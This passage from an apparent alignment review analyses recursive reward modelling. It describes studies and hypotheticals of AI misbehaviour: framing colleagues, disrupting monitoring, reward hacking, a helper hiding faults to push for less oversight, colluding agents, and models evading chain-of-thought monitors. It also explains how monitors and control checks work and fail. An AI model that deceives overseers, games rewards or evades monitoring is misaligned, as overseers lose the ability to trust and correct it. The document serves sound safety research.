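| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the average comes from a single test. The prompt runs with the most striking misbehaviour had lower averages, between 4.0% and 6.4%. The pattern also varied by model. The smaller GPT-OSS model disrupted monitoring in 18% of cases but framed a colleague in only 4%.

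To separate the effect of cheating from that of training in general, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but disabled the cheats. In the document runs, Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also begun to misbehave slightly. The documents alone had already increased misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model, an effect that Anthropic had not reported. In the runs that combined documents and prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model misbehaved significantly less than before.

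Part of the difference from Anthropic's result may come from how Golechha and colleagues scored the answers. They found that the original scoring counted gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misbehaviour, so they used a stricter judge that counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm or deception.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports mixed results. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to exploit its rewards sabotaged oversight more often than its comparison model. But a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of such exploits showed 0% misalignment on the paper's main measure.

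On this evidence, learning to cheat sometimes leads to wider misbehaviour, but not always. The misbehaviour was concentrated in one test, which involved framing a colleague. This is only partly reassuring for recursive reward modelling, because framing a colleague means giving false information about someone else's conduct, and a helper's whole job is to give people information about another agent's work.

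### A helper that misleads the person

A helper's inner failure becomes an outer failure through the judgements that train the next reward model. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes these judgements as the output of a process whose inputs are the agent's behaviour and the person's preferences. In recursive reward modelling, earlier agents are part of that process. The third reward model receives only the resulting judgements, so it can't separate the person's contribution from A2's.

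Suppose A2 has learned to aim for high scores over the long run and infers that these are easier to get when people check AI systems less. During A3's training, A2 reviews 20,000 papers, 100 of which use faulty analyses to claim that AI reviewers need very little checking. A2 finds the fault in each of these 100 papers and doesn't mention it, but reviews everything else perfectly. The table compares this A2 with an honest A2 that makes random errors in 1% of its reviews.

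| | Honest A2 with random errors | A2 with an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reviews in total | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong reviews of the 100 faulty papers about checking | About 1 | 100 |
| Chance that rechecking 100 random reviews finds an error | 63% | 39% |

The honest A2 has a higher average error rate than the A2 with an aim, but its errors fall on all kinds of papers and point in different directions, so the third reward model can average many of them out. The errors of the A2 with an aim all train the reward model to approve papers that argue for less checking, which gives A3 an incentive to write such papers. If an expert finds one of these errors, it looks like an ordinary mistake.

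Asking several copies of A2 won't help if they share its aim. They would all withhold the same objection, and their agreement would make the person more confident. The third reward model could add to the problem if engineers build it from the same base model as A2. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on different base models, including some trained on identical data. This is evidence that reward models inherit leanings from their base models, but it doesn't show that they inherit aims.

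The 100 bad reviews make up only 0.5% of the total, but a small share of biased data can have a large effect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), adding just 0.7% list-favouring data raised a reward model's preference for answers with lists from 51% to 77.5%. A bias about one topic may need even less data, because few other judgements bear on that topic.

### A biased model that shapes its own reward

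In the closest experiment to this route, a model skews the data for its own reward model rather than for another agent's. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a small language model to respond to requests containing the phrase "can you" with either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers to 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer to each request with the worst.

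In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. For human raters, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. A reward model trained on the pairs learned to favour the word. When two answers had otherwise similar content, it preferred the one that mentioned AI in 76.9% of cases, whereas GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't in 79.4%. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to nearly 100%.

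This did not require anyone to be deceived. The judgements were reasonable, since the preferred answers really were better, but the reward model generalised incorrectly from them. A2 could likewise skew A3's reward without making a false statement, by describing the faults of some papers more clearly than those of others.

Hahm and colleagues also used the biased data to train reward models for two new models that had no such link between quality and mentions of AI. The share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, much smaller increases than in the original model. This step matters most for a sequence of agents, because the bias passed through a reward model into models that hadn't produced the data.

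The researchers planted the bias, and the model needed no understanding of its training to pass it on, so the experiment doesn't show that models skew their data in pursuit of an aim. The researchers leave open whether such a link between bias and quality emerges naturally. They found that selecting answers by reward amplified nine other planted biases, including brand promotion and a tendency towards self-preservation.

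### Competition for the final output

Models without per-episode myopia might also compete for control of the sequence's final output, as Hubinger warns, because each could value it differently.

The agents could develop different values because each trains on a different reward model, with its own faults. Suppose A1 has come to favour papers with simple statistics, and A2 papers with surprising results. A1 never writes or reviews a paper, but it can report nonexistent errors in complicated analyses to make the person reject reviews that accept those analyses. A2 then has a reason not to mention complicated analyses in its reviews when they support a surprising result, so that nobody asks A1 about them. As a result, A3 learns from verdicts that reflect this conflict rather than the quality of its papers.

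Hubinger expects such competition to make the final system less useful as well as less aligned. In this example, the person loses accurate reports on the analyses that are hardest to check without help, so A3's papers get worse.

Agents with the *same* aim would have no reason to compete. If all the agents are copies of one model, A1 could vouch for A2's misleading reviews, and the person would see agreement instead of a conflict that might prompt them to investigate. Using different models at each level makes this cooperation less likely, but also makes the agents' aims more likely to conflict.

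Ordinary training gives a helper little incentive to compete, just as it gives a reward model little incentive to steer its agent. Engineers could accidentally create such an incentive, for example by rewarding A2 partly for the quality of A3's finished papers. This would train A2 to optimize for the final output, even though it might look like a sensible way to encourage useful help.

### The cycle over three levels

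Joined together, the two directions form a cycle:

1. At level 1, the first reward model overrates checks that sound certain, and A1 learns to seek its grader's approval.
2. At level 2, A1 helps the person judge A2's reviews. It expects graders to dislike doubt, so it declares doubtful analyses sound. The second reward model then learns to favour reviews that raise few objections, and A2 learns to seek approval too.
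3. At level 3, A2 helps the person judge A3's papers and leaves out objections. The third reward model learns to favour papers with hidden faults. By now the work is much harder for the person to check than it was at level 1.

Each turn of the cycle depends on several premises, and the evidence for them varies:

| Premise | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model overrates some of an agent's work, and the agent exploits this | Observed | Many training experiments, including those with language model judges |
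| The agent learns a general aim or wider misbehaviour, not only the exploit | Observed in some models | Højmark and colleagues; Golechha and colleagues |
| The agent pursues that aim when it helps to judge another agent | Only argued | None from an actual sequence |
| The helper's bad advice leads the person to wrong judgements | Observed for mistaken advice, argued for advice with an aim | Recchia and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
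| The next reward model learns the resulting bias | Observed with planted biases | Hahm and colleagues; *From Lists to Emojis* |
| The next agent acquires an aim from that reward model and carries it up another level | Only argued | A planted bias did pass to new models, but nobody tested them as helpers |

Some evidence on the fourth premise comes from agents that mislead people about their own work. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that people made more errors in judging a model's answers after it had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in particular accepted more wrong answers as correct. The evaluators had only three minutes for a question about a text and ten minutes for a program, so the effect might be smaller with more time. A helper differs from these agents because people consult it to find out what is wrong with someone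 else's work.

An argument from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, bears on the third premise. Apollo expects that an automated researcher with a hidden agenda would do its job while subtly influencing its own training through decisions about research directions, resources and training environments. A helper in recursive reward modelling has less freedom than such a researcher, but its advice affects training more directly.

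No experiment has yet connected all these steps. The weakest part of the case is the claim that an aim transfers from one role to another. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may attend to graders in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation. Giving advice on another agent's work could resemble either case.

The cycle can also begin with a correct reward model. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct throughout, and A1 could do the same. Perfecting the first reward model, the easiest for people to check, would therefore prevent only one of the two ways the cycle can begin.

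### What could break or damp the cycle

Most faulty rewards may teach only narrow exploits, which is the simplest reason for optimism. Several of Golechha and colleagues' models learned to cheat without misbehaving much in other ways. If A2 learns only to invent guidelines, its help gets worse, but it has no reason to hide anything from the person.

An A2 that seeks approval may still be a good helper if it expects graders to reward accuracy. If it seeks approval only in the current review, it has no reason to influence what A3 becomes. The example about papers that argue for less checking works only if A2's aim extends to later reviews, which is also one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. An A2 without such an aim can still do harm by telling the person what it thinks graders like, but its errors will cluster around the graders' known weaknesses, where people can look for them.

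Collecting new comparisons can also weaken a bias. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected comparisons from the trained model, added them to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the original model. Mentions of AI rose about as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, most of the new comparisons were between two answers that both mentioned AI, so they did not train the reward model to favour the word. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. This correction might not occur if a helper misleads the person only about rare papers, because most of the new comparisons would never show its bias.

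Replacing the reward model isn't a reliable solution either. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models that didn't favour mentions of AI. Selecting answers by their scores still increased such mentions, because the model's better answers contained them. The increase disappeared only when answers that mentioned AI were about as good as those that didn't. At level 3, engineers could try to break a similar link by asking A2 for an equally detailed case for and against every paper. That would make it harder for A2 to favour some papers through its choice of detail, though A2 could still leave out a fatal fault.

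Another proposed remedy for wider misbehaviour is to tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. Højmark and colleagues describe earlier evidence that this partly helps, but Golechha and colleagues' results are less encouraging. In their six runs with different instructions, the rates of framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring were highest with instructions of this kind, though the results were not clear-cut.

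People can also target their rechecks at papers that a helper might have a reason to misjudge. In the example with 20,000 papers, rechecking 100 random reviews has a 39% chance of finding any of A2's deliberate omissions. If experts instead recheck the 100 papers that argue for less checking, they'll find that every review leaves out a fault, a pattern that is hard to mistake for chance. This works only if people can guess which papers to target. Papers about the oversight of AI are an obvious first choice, but an aim that A2 picked up from an unnoticed fault in its reward could concern almost anything.

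The cycle is easier to prevent than to undo. If engineers discover A2's omissions only after training A3, retraining A2 will leave the misleading verdicts in the third reward model's data. People would have to judge the affected papers again with independent help, and A3 may already have learned an aim that better scores alone won't remove.

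## Checking models for unwanted optimisation

Retraining A2 doesn't repair an A3 that learned from its bad advice, so engineers would want to know whether A2 has an aim of its own before anyone uses it as a helper. Good behaviour in training is surprisingly weak evidence. Say an agent has written n papers without misconduct and will write m more under exactly the same conditions. If every rate of misconduct seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one dishonest paper among the next m is

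m / (m + n + 1)

After 20,000 clean papers, that is about 5% for the next 1,000 papers and 50% for the next 20,000. A deceptive agent makes matters worse, because it looks for signs that conditions have changed. Hubinger therefore proposes checks that include transparency tools, which examine what a network computes as well as what it does. The probes that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent are a simple example.

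| Check | Who inspects A3 | When | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency tools alone | A person without a helper | Usually after training | Engineers discard the model and start again |
| Intermittent oversight | A person with an earlier model | At intervals during training | Engineers go back to an earlier version or change the method |
| Relaxed adversarial training | A person with an earlier model | Throughout training | The loss rises, so training changes the model |

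### A person alone

The first check lets engineers throw away a model that fails and try again. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golfing term for a second attempt without penalty, borrowing the word from the researcher Chris Olah.

A pass is weaker evidence that a model has no hidden aim when training often produces models that do. For example, an inspection might catch 90% of models with a hidden aim and wrongly reject 5% of the others. If one model in ten has a hidden aim, only 1.2% of the models that pass have one. If nine in ten do, the figure is 49%. In that second case, engineers who keep retraining until a model passes will end up about half the time with a hidden aim that the inspection missed, so after a failure they should also change the training method.

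Hubinger thinks this check could plausibly catch a proxy, such as the CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level. He doubts that it would catch deceptive alignment, because the tools would have to work on a model that is trying to mislead them. He thinks engineers probably have to build the checks into training so that deception never develops.

His version of single-level reward modelling partly does this. The person inspects the internal workings of the reward model for any optimisation and those of the agent for a lack of myopia, and training uses the person's feedback on both. The person still has no helper.

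This is hardly realistic at level 3, since the person can't judge even A3's papers unaided. A1's job at level 1 is simple, but its network isn't necessarily simple. If all the agents are copies of one large model, A1 is as hard to interpret as A3.

### An earlier model as helper

In intermittent oversight, a person inspects the new model with help from an earlier one. For example, Amp(A2), a person with access to A2, would oversee A3. They would use transparency tools to read A3's internal activity and search for inputs that make it misbehave. Hubinger designed the check for imitative amplification but notes that it also suits recursive reward modelling.

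The inspections have to be frequent because a model that has become deceptive may start to make its deception harder to find. Saving versions of the model frequently also helps. If engineers save 16 versions of A3 between two inspections and the last version fails, they can inspect the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Four further inspections identify the first faulty version, provided that the fault persisted once it appeared and the overseer can recognise it in every version. Engineers can then resume training from the version before it, with a correction.

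In imitative amplification, the overseer is always at least as strong as anything the model has learned to imitate, although the model may still overtake the overseer by doing the same work more efficiently. Recursive reward modelling lacks this advantage, because A3 learns to earn high scores and nothing keeps its abilities close to those of a person with A2. Reward modelling might also produce more deception than imitation does, but Hubinger suggests that it might produce helpers that are better at using transparency tools.

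A2 would have to learn to use them, which raises a problem Hubinger discusses in connection with debate. Training a model to recognise deception in a network seems to require examples of deceptive networks, which engineers are trying not to create. Researchers can plant an aim, as Marks and colleagues did with their hidden-objective model, but an aim that arises by itself may look different inside the network.

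### Putting the verdict into the loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the *loss*. Relaxed adversarial training adds the overseer's verdict to it:

loss = task loss + λ · P

- The task loss falls as the agent's scores rise. For a reward model, it falls as predictions of human judgements improve.
- P is the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model would behave catastrophically in use.
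- λ is the weight that engineers give to this estimate.

Hubinger applies the penalty to both the agent and the reward model at every level. Because the penalty applies from the start of training, it could steer training away from deception before any develops, whereas intermittent oversight may have to detect deception that already exists.

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly and trains the model on them. Some situations are impossible to produce in advance, however. The overseer might want to know what A3 would do if it learned that no other laboratory could ever repeat its experiment. Faking this convincingly could be very hard. The relaxed version, an idea of Paul Christiano's, only asks for a description of the situation. The overseer then estimates two probabilities from what it can read in the network:

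P = P(the description applies in use) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if it applies)

The goal is to find the description with the largest product. If nobody can repeat the experiment in 10% of projects, and the overseer thinks that A3 would invent data in 30% of those, P is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The true probability of misconduct in a project could be higher, since A3 might misbehave in other situations too.

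An overseer who can't read the network should keep P high. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is good. But a good model then has to be readable enough for the overseer to lower P, and it isn't known whether training can find a model that is that readable and still as capable as its competitors. If it can't, no competitive model will pass the check. Hubinger thinks that training directly on the check could make a pass more likely than intermittent oversight would, though it would take much more oversight work.

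One attempt to make the idea practical is *Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022), which proposes searching over a network's internal states instead of its inputs. One reader welcomed this as a way to implement something like relaxed adversarial training, but asked what pressures the training would put on the network, even one that isn't deceptive.

### Why myopia is hard to verify

Checking for a condition that rules out deception may be easier than checking for deception itself. Hubinger's main candidate is myopia, because an agent that gives no weight to later episodes has no reason to behave well now in order to influence them.

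Per-step myopia would be the easier kind to verify, but A3 receives reward only for finished papers. Training therefore selects against per-step myopia, favouring agents whose early steps take the later reward into account. Any A3 that had learned its task would fail a check for per-step myopia.

The remaining condition is per-episode myopia, which is looser. When A3 makes a choice at step 10 of a 40-step project, the stricter condition treats any influence from the expected value of step 11 or later as a warning sign. Under the looser one, steps 11 to 40 are supposed to influence the choice, and only the next project is not. The overseer has to find out where this influence stops in the network, or whether it stops at all. Many choices help with both the current project and the next. For example, careful notes help A3 finish the current paper and also help with the next one, so the overseer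 would have to establish which benefit led A3 to take them.

Hubinger accepts that this check may be unworkable. Someone would then need to find another condition that rules out deception and that an overseer can verify in an agent trained by recursive reward modelling.

### Foresight from the overseer

Engineers could also change the reward so that per-step myopia no longer prevents useful work. *MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does this by moving the foresight from the agent to the overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it in the episode. MONA trains the action at step t only on

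r(I, t) + r(A, t)

- r(I, t) is the immediate reward at step t.
- r(A, t) is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task.

For example, A3 has to write a rule for excluding faulty samples before it collects any data. A vague rule would let it drop inconvenient samples later.

| Rule | Approval when A3 writes the rule | Reward for the finished paper |
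|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 | 7 |
| Vague | 3 | 9 |

Ordinary training favours the vague rule because it leads to a score of 9. MONA never counts that score towards the step at which A3 wrote the rule, so it favours the clear rule as long as the overseer sees no merit in a vague one. The overseer doesn't need to work out how A3 might exploit a vague rule.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training encouraged easy tests over correct programs. In the second, a model prepared a loan application and then decided on it. Ordinary training led it to pass along information that it should have removed in the first step. In the third, an agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training,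 it learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes. MONA largely prevented these strategies without requiring the overseer to detect them.

This is good evidence that the mechanism blocks the kind of plan the researchers designed it to block. But the language model tasks had only two steps, far fewer than a research project has.

MONA also does not prevent *single-step* reward hacking. A3 can still learn to write one table of invented data if it looks good enough to earn approval immediately. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as the easier problem, because the overseer judges one action instead of a plan spread over many. They describe the method as a trade-off between the two problems, which engineers can adjust by changing how much of the foresight comes from optimisation and how much from approval.

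The trade has serious drawbacks for recursive reward modelling. Judging 500 papers requires 500 verdicts, but approving 40 steps in each paper requires 20,000, unless a reward model learns to predict the approvals. A3 would also stop learning strategies whose value nobody can see until the end. Engineers might try to recover some of these strategies by training the overseer's approval to predict the final scores. But if a vague rule tends to precede high scores, the overseer will then learn to approve of vague rules, which restores the long-range incentive.

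### A myopic signal doesn't prove myopic reasoning

MONA specifies how engineers compute the reward, but it doesn't directly specify how the trained network chooses. Three versions of A3 could all write the clear rule and receive 6 for it. One compares the possible rules by the immediate approval it expects for each, another follows a habit, and the third aims to become a helper on later projects and expects approval to get it there. The training signal can't distinguish between them, just as a correct reward couldn't distinguish an agent that pursued the coin from one that pursued the end of the level.

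Long-range aims could also come from earlier training. A language model is trained on a great deal of text by people who plan ahead, and it may have had ordinary reinforcement learning on long tasks before its training as A3. MONA doesn't reward such aims, but it doesn't remove one that never reduces the approval the agent receives.

A behavioural test could give A3 the same decision twice, once with a later project that depends on it and once without. If the choice changes, A3 isn't myopic. If it stays the same, A3 may be myopic or may have recognised the test, so engineers still need someone to look inside the network. MONA gives them an agent for which the simpler, per-step check makes sense.

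### An inspection result is another learned score

Hubinger remarks that engineers could treat oversight as a form of approval and compute one signal for both the quality of an answer and the risk of catastrophe. This is convenient, but it also exposes the main difficulty with relaxed adversarial training. The overseer's estimate P, like the reward model's score, stands in for something nobody can observe directly. People can test P on networks whose aims they know, but training then changes the network in whatever way lowers P. This raises the outer alignment question again, because people need to know whether P is still accurate for the networks that training produces.

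It may not be, because training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal a behaviour instead of giving it up. Training on the check can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough bad models. The following invented figures extend the earlier inspection example, which wrongly rejects 5% of good models:

| | Check used only as a test | Check trained on, accuracy falls a lot | Check trained on, accuracy falls a little |
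|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a hidden aim, before the check | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Share of these that the check misses | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Models with a hidden aim, among those that pass | 1.2% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

In both trained-on cases, training more than halves the number of bad models. In the middle column, however, a model that passes is almost three times as likely to be bad as one that passes a check that wasn't trained on. Engineers have to find out empirically which column applies, and they can't measure how many bad models a check misses unless they have some that they know are bad.

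One defence of relaxed adversarial training is that the overseer only has to be right before a model becomes deceptive. If the penalty always works early enough, engineers never face a deceptive model, only one that has overfitted to an imperfect score. This is an advantage over inspecting a finished model, but ordinary overfitting is enough to cause trouble, as with the judge that could accept a colon as a solution.

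Engineers could also keep one inspection out of the loss and use it only for rare decisions. Choosing one of ten finished models by its inspection result applies at most about 3.3 bits of selection, where each bit halves the number of options, whereas a penalty in the loss acts at every update. The reserved inspection will therefore stay informative for much longer, though it becomes less so each time engineers change the training method to get a better result from it.

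### Reading chains of thought in 2026

Transparency tools remain hard to apply to large models, but many current models write out a *chain of thought*, their reasoning in words, before they act. Reading it is a comparatively easy way to inspect a model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that if training doesn't score the reasoning directly, the reasoning may contain things that training discourages in outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. But the reasoning may leave out some of what the network computes.

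OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict relevant properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. A related measure, *controllability*, is how often a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, for instance to avoid a certain word. Low controllability is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a study of more than 13 models in which most succeeded less than 10% of the time and reinforcement learning had lowered their controllability.

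Six months later, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra, which the company released in September. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of cases. Two earlier models managed this far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

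When nobody encouraged Astra to avoid monitoring, its monitorability fell mainly because it wrote shorter and less informative chains of thought. Much of the drop disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the worrying findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Apollo Research's tests of Astra weaken the second point. At one reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

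To avoid training on the checks themselves, OpenAI recommends in guidelines from September 2026 that the automated graders that assign reward should not see a model's chain of thought. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the guidelines. This rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis of the consequences.

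Astra's case suggests that the rule is sensible but not sufficient. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct grading of chains of thought, yet monitorability fell anyway. The company is still investigating the cause. It found that controllability rose along with the ability to do tasks without writing down any reasoning. If that growing ability is driving the decline, a model could become harder to monitor simply by becoming more capable.

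The rule also has a drawback for recursive reward modelling. Leike and colleagues allow people to give feedback on the reasoning behind an outcome as well as on the outcome itself. If A2 reads A3's reasoning while it helps the person score a paper, that reasoning starts to affect the reward. Engineers would need one helper that sees only the paper and assists with scoring, and another that reads the reasoning and can only raise an alarm. The person scoring the paper would then lose useful evidence. A3 might write in its reasoning that it had made up 28 values, and the paper could still receive a high score until someone acted on the alarm.

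OpenAI has proposed making monitorability a condition for building stronger models. It says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalises, but the system card doesn't state the limit. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, the first of which would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) connects this focus to OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

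ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. This resembles intermittent oversight more than relaxed adversarial training, as long as nobody trains the models on the results.

### What a complete argument has to contain

No single check establishes that an agent is safe to use. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. It divides a top-level claim into smaller claims and shows why these are sufficient. It should also address known reasons it might fail.

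*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for an agent much like A3, which does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. Engineers train the agent through debate, and continue to train it while it is in use. The argument rests on four claims, each of which has a counterpart in recursive reward modelling:

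| Claim in the sketch | What it concerns | Counterpart for A3 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well in the debate game implies being mostly honest | The objective | The papers that score highest are honest ones |
| The agent has become good at the game | The trained model | A3 has explored widely and learned to earn high scores |
| The agent won't become much less honest in use | Deployment | A3 stays honest on new projects and as a helper |
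| The setting tolerates some errors | Deployment | No small number of bad papers does serious harm |

The claim about the objective concerns outer alignment. Inner alignment is harder to match to a claim, because a deceptively aligned A3 could satisfy the first two claims throughout training by earning high scores with honest papers. The argument against such an agent therefore depends heavily on the third claim. Continued training supports that claim if people notice dishonesty soon after it begins, and the fourth claim covers the harm done in the meantime, much like Christiano's low-stakes assumption. A reliable transparency check would strengthen the third claim considerably by providing evidence about what A3 is aiming for before A3 can act on it.

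Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". It would have to be even stronger with several levels. A person can judge A3's papers accurately only if A2 stays honest as a helper, so the first claim at level 3 depends on the third claim at level 2. If each of three levels needs four claims, and each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all twelve are true is 78%.

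*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers use safety cases. In industries with long experience of them, engineers work on the argument throughout a system's life and use it to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after the system exists, to justify it. For recursive reward modelling, the older practice would mean drafting the argument for level 3 before training A2. Researchers might then notice, early enough to act, that they had no way of checking A2's honesty as a helper.

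Developers are beginning to use safety cases, although The Indian Express quotes OpenAI calling them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar division of work over time. During training, when alignment is least certain, the company relies more on isolating and monitoring its models. After deployment, it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

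Apollo Research will examine part of this argument from inside OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the four claims Apollo plans to assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims about tests and internal use depend partly on the claim about detection. If a model had made three independent attempts at subversion, a monitor that catches 90% of attempts would have a 0.1% chance of missing all three, while one that catches 10% would have a 73% chance. With the weaker monitor, a clean record would be very little evidence that the model had made no attempts.
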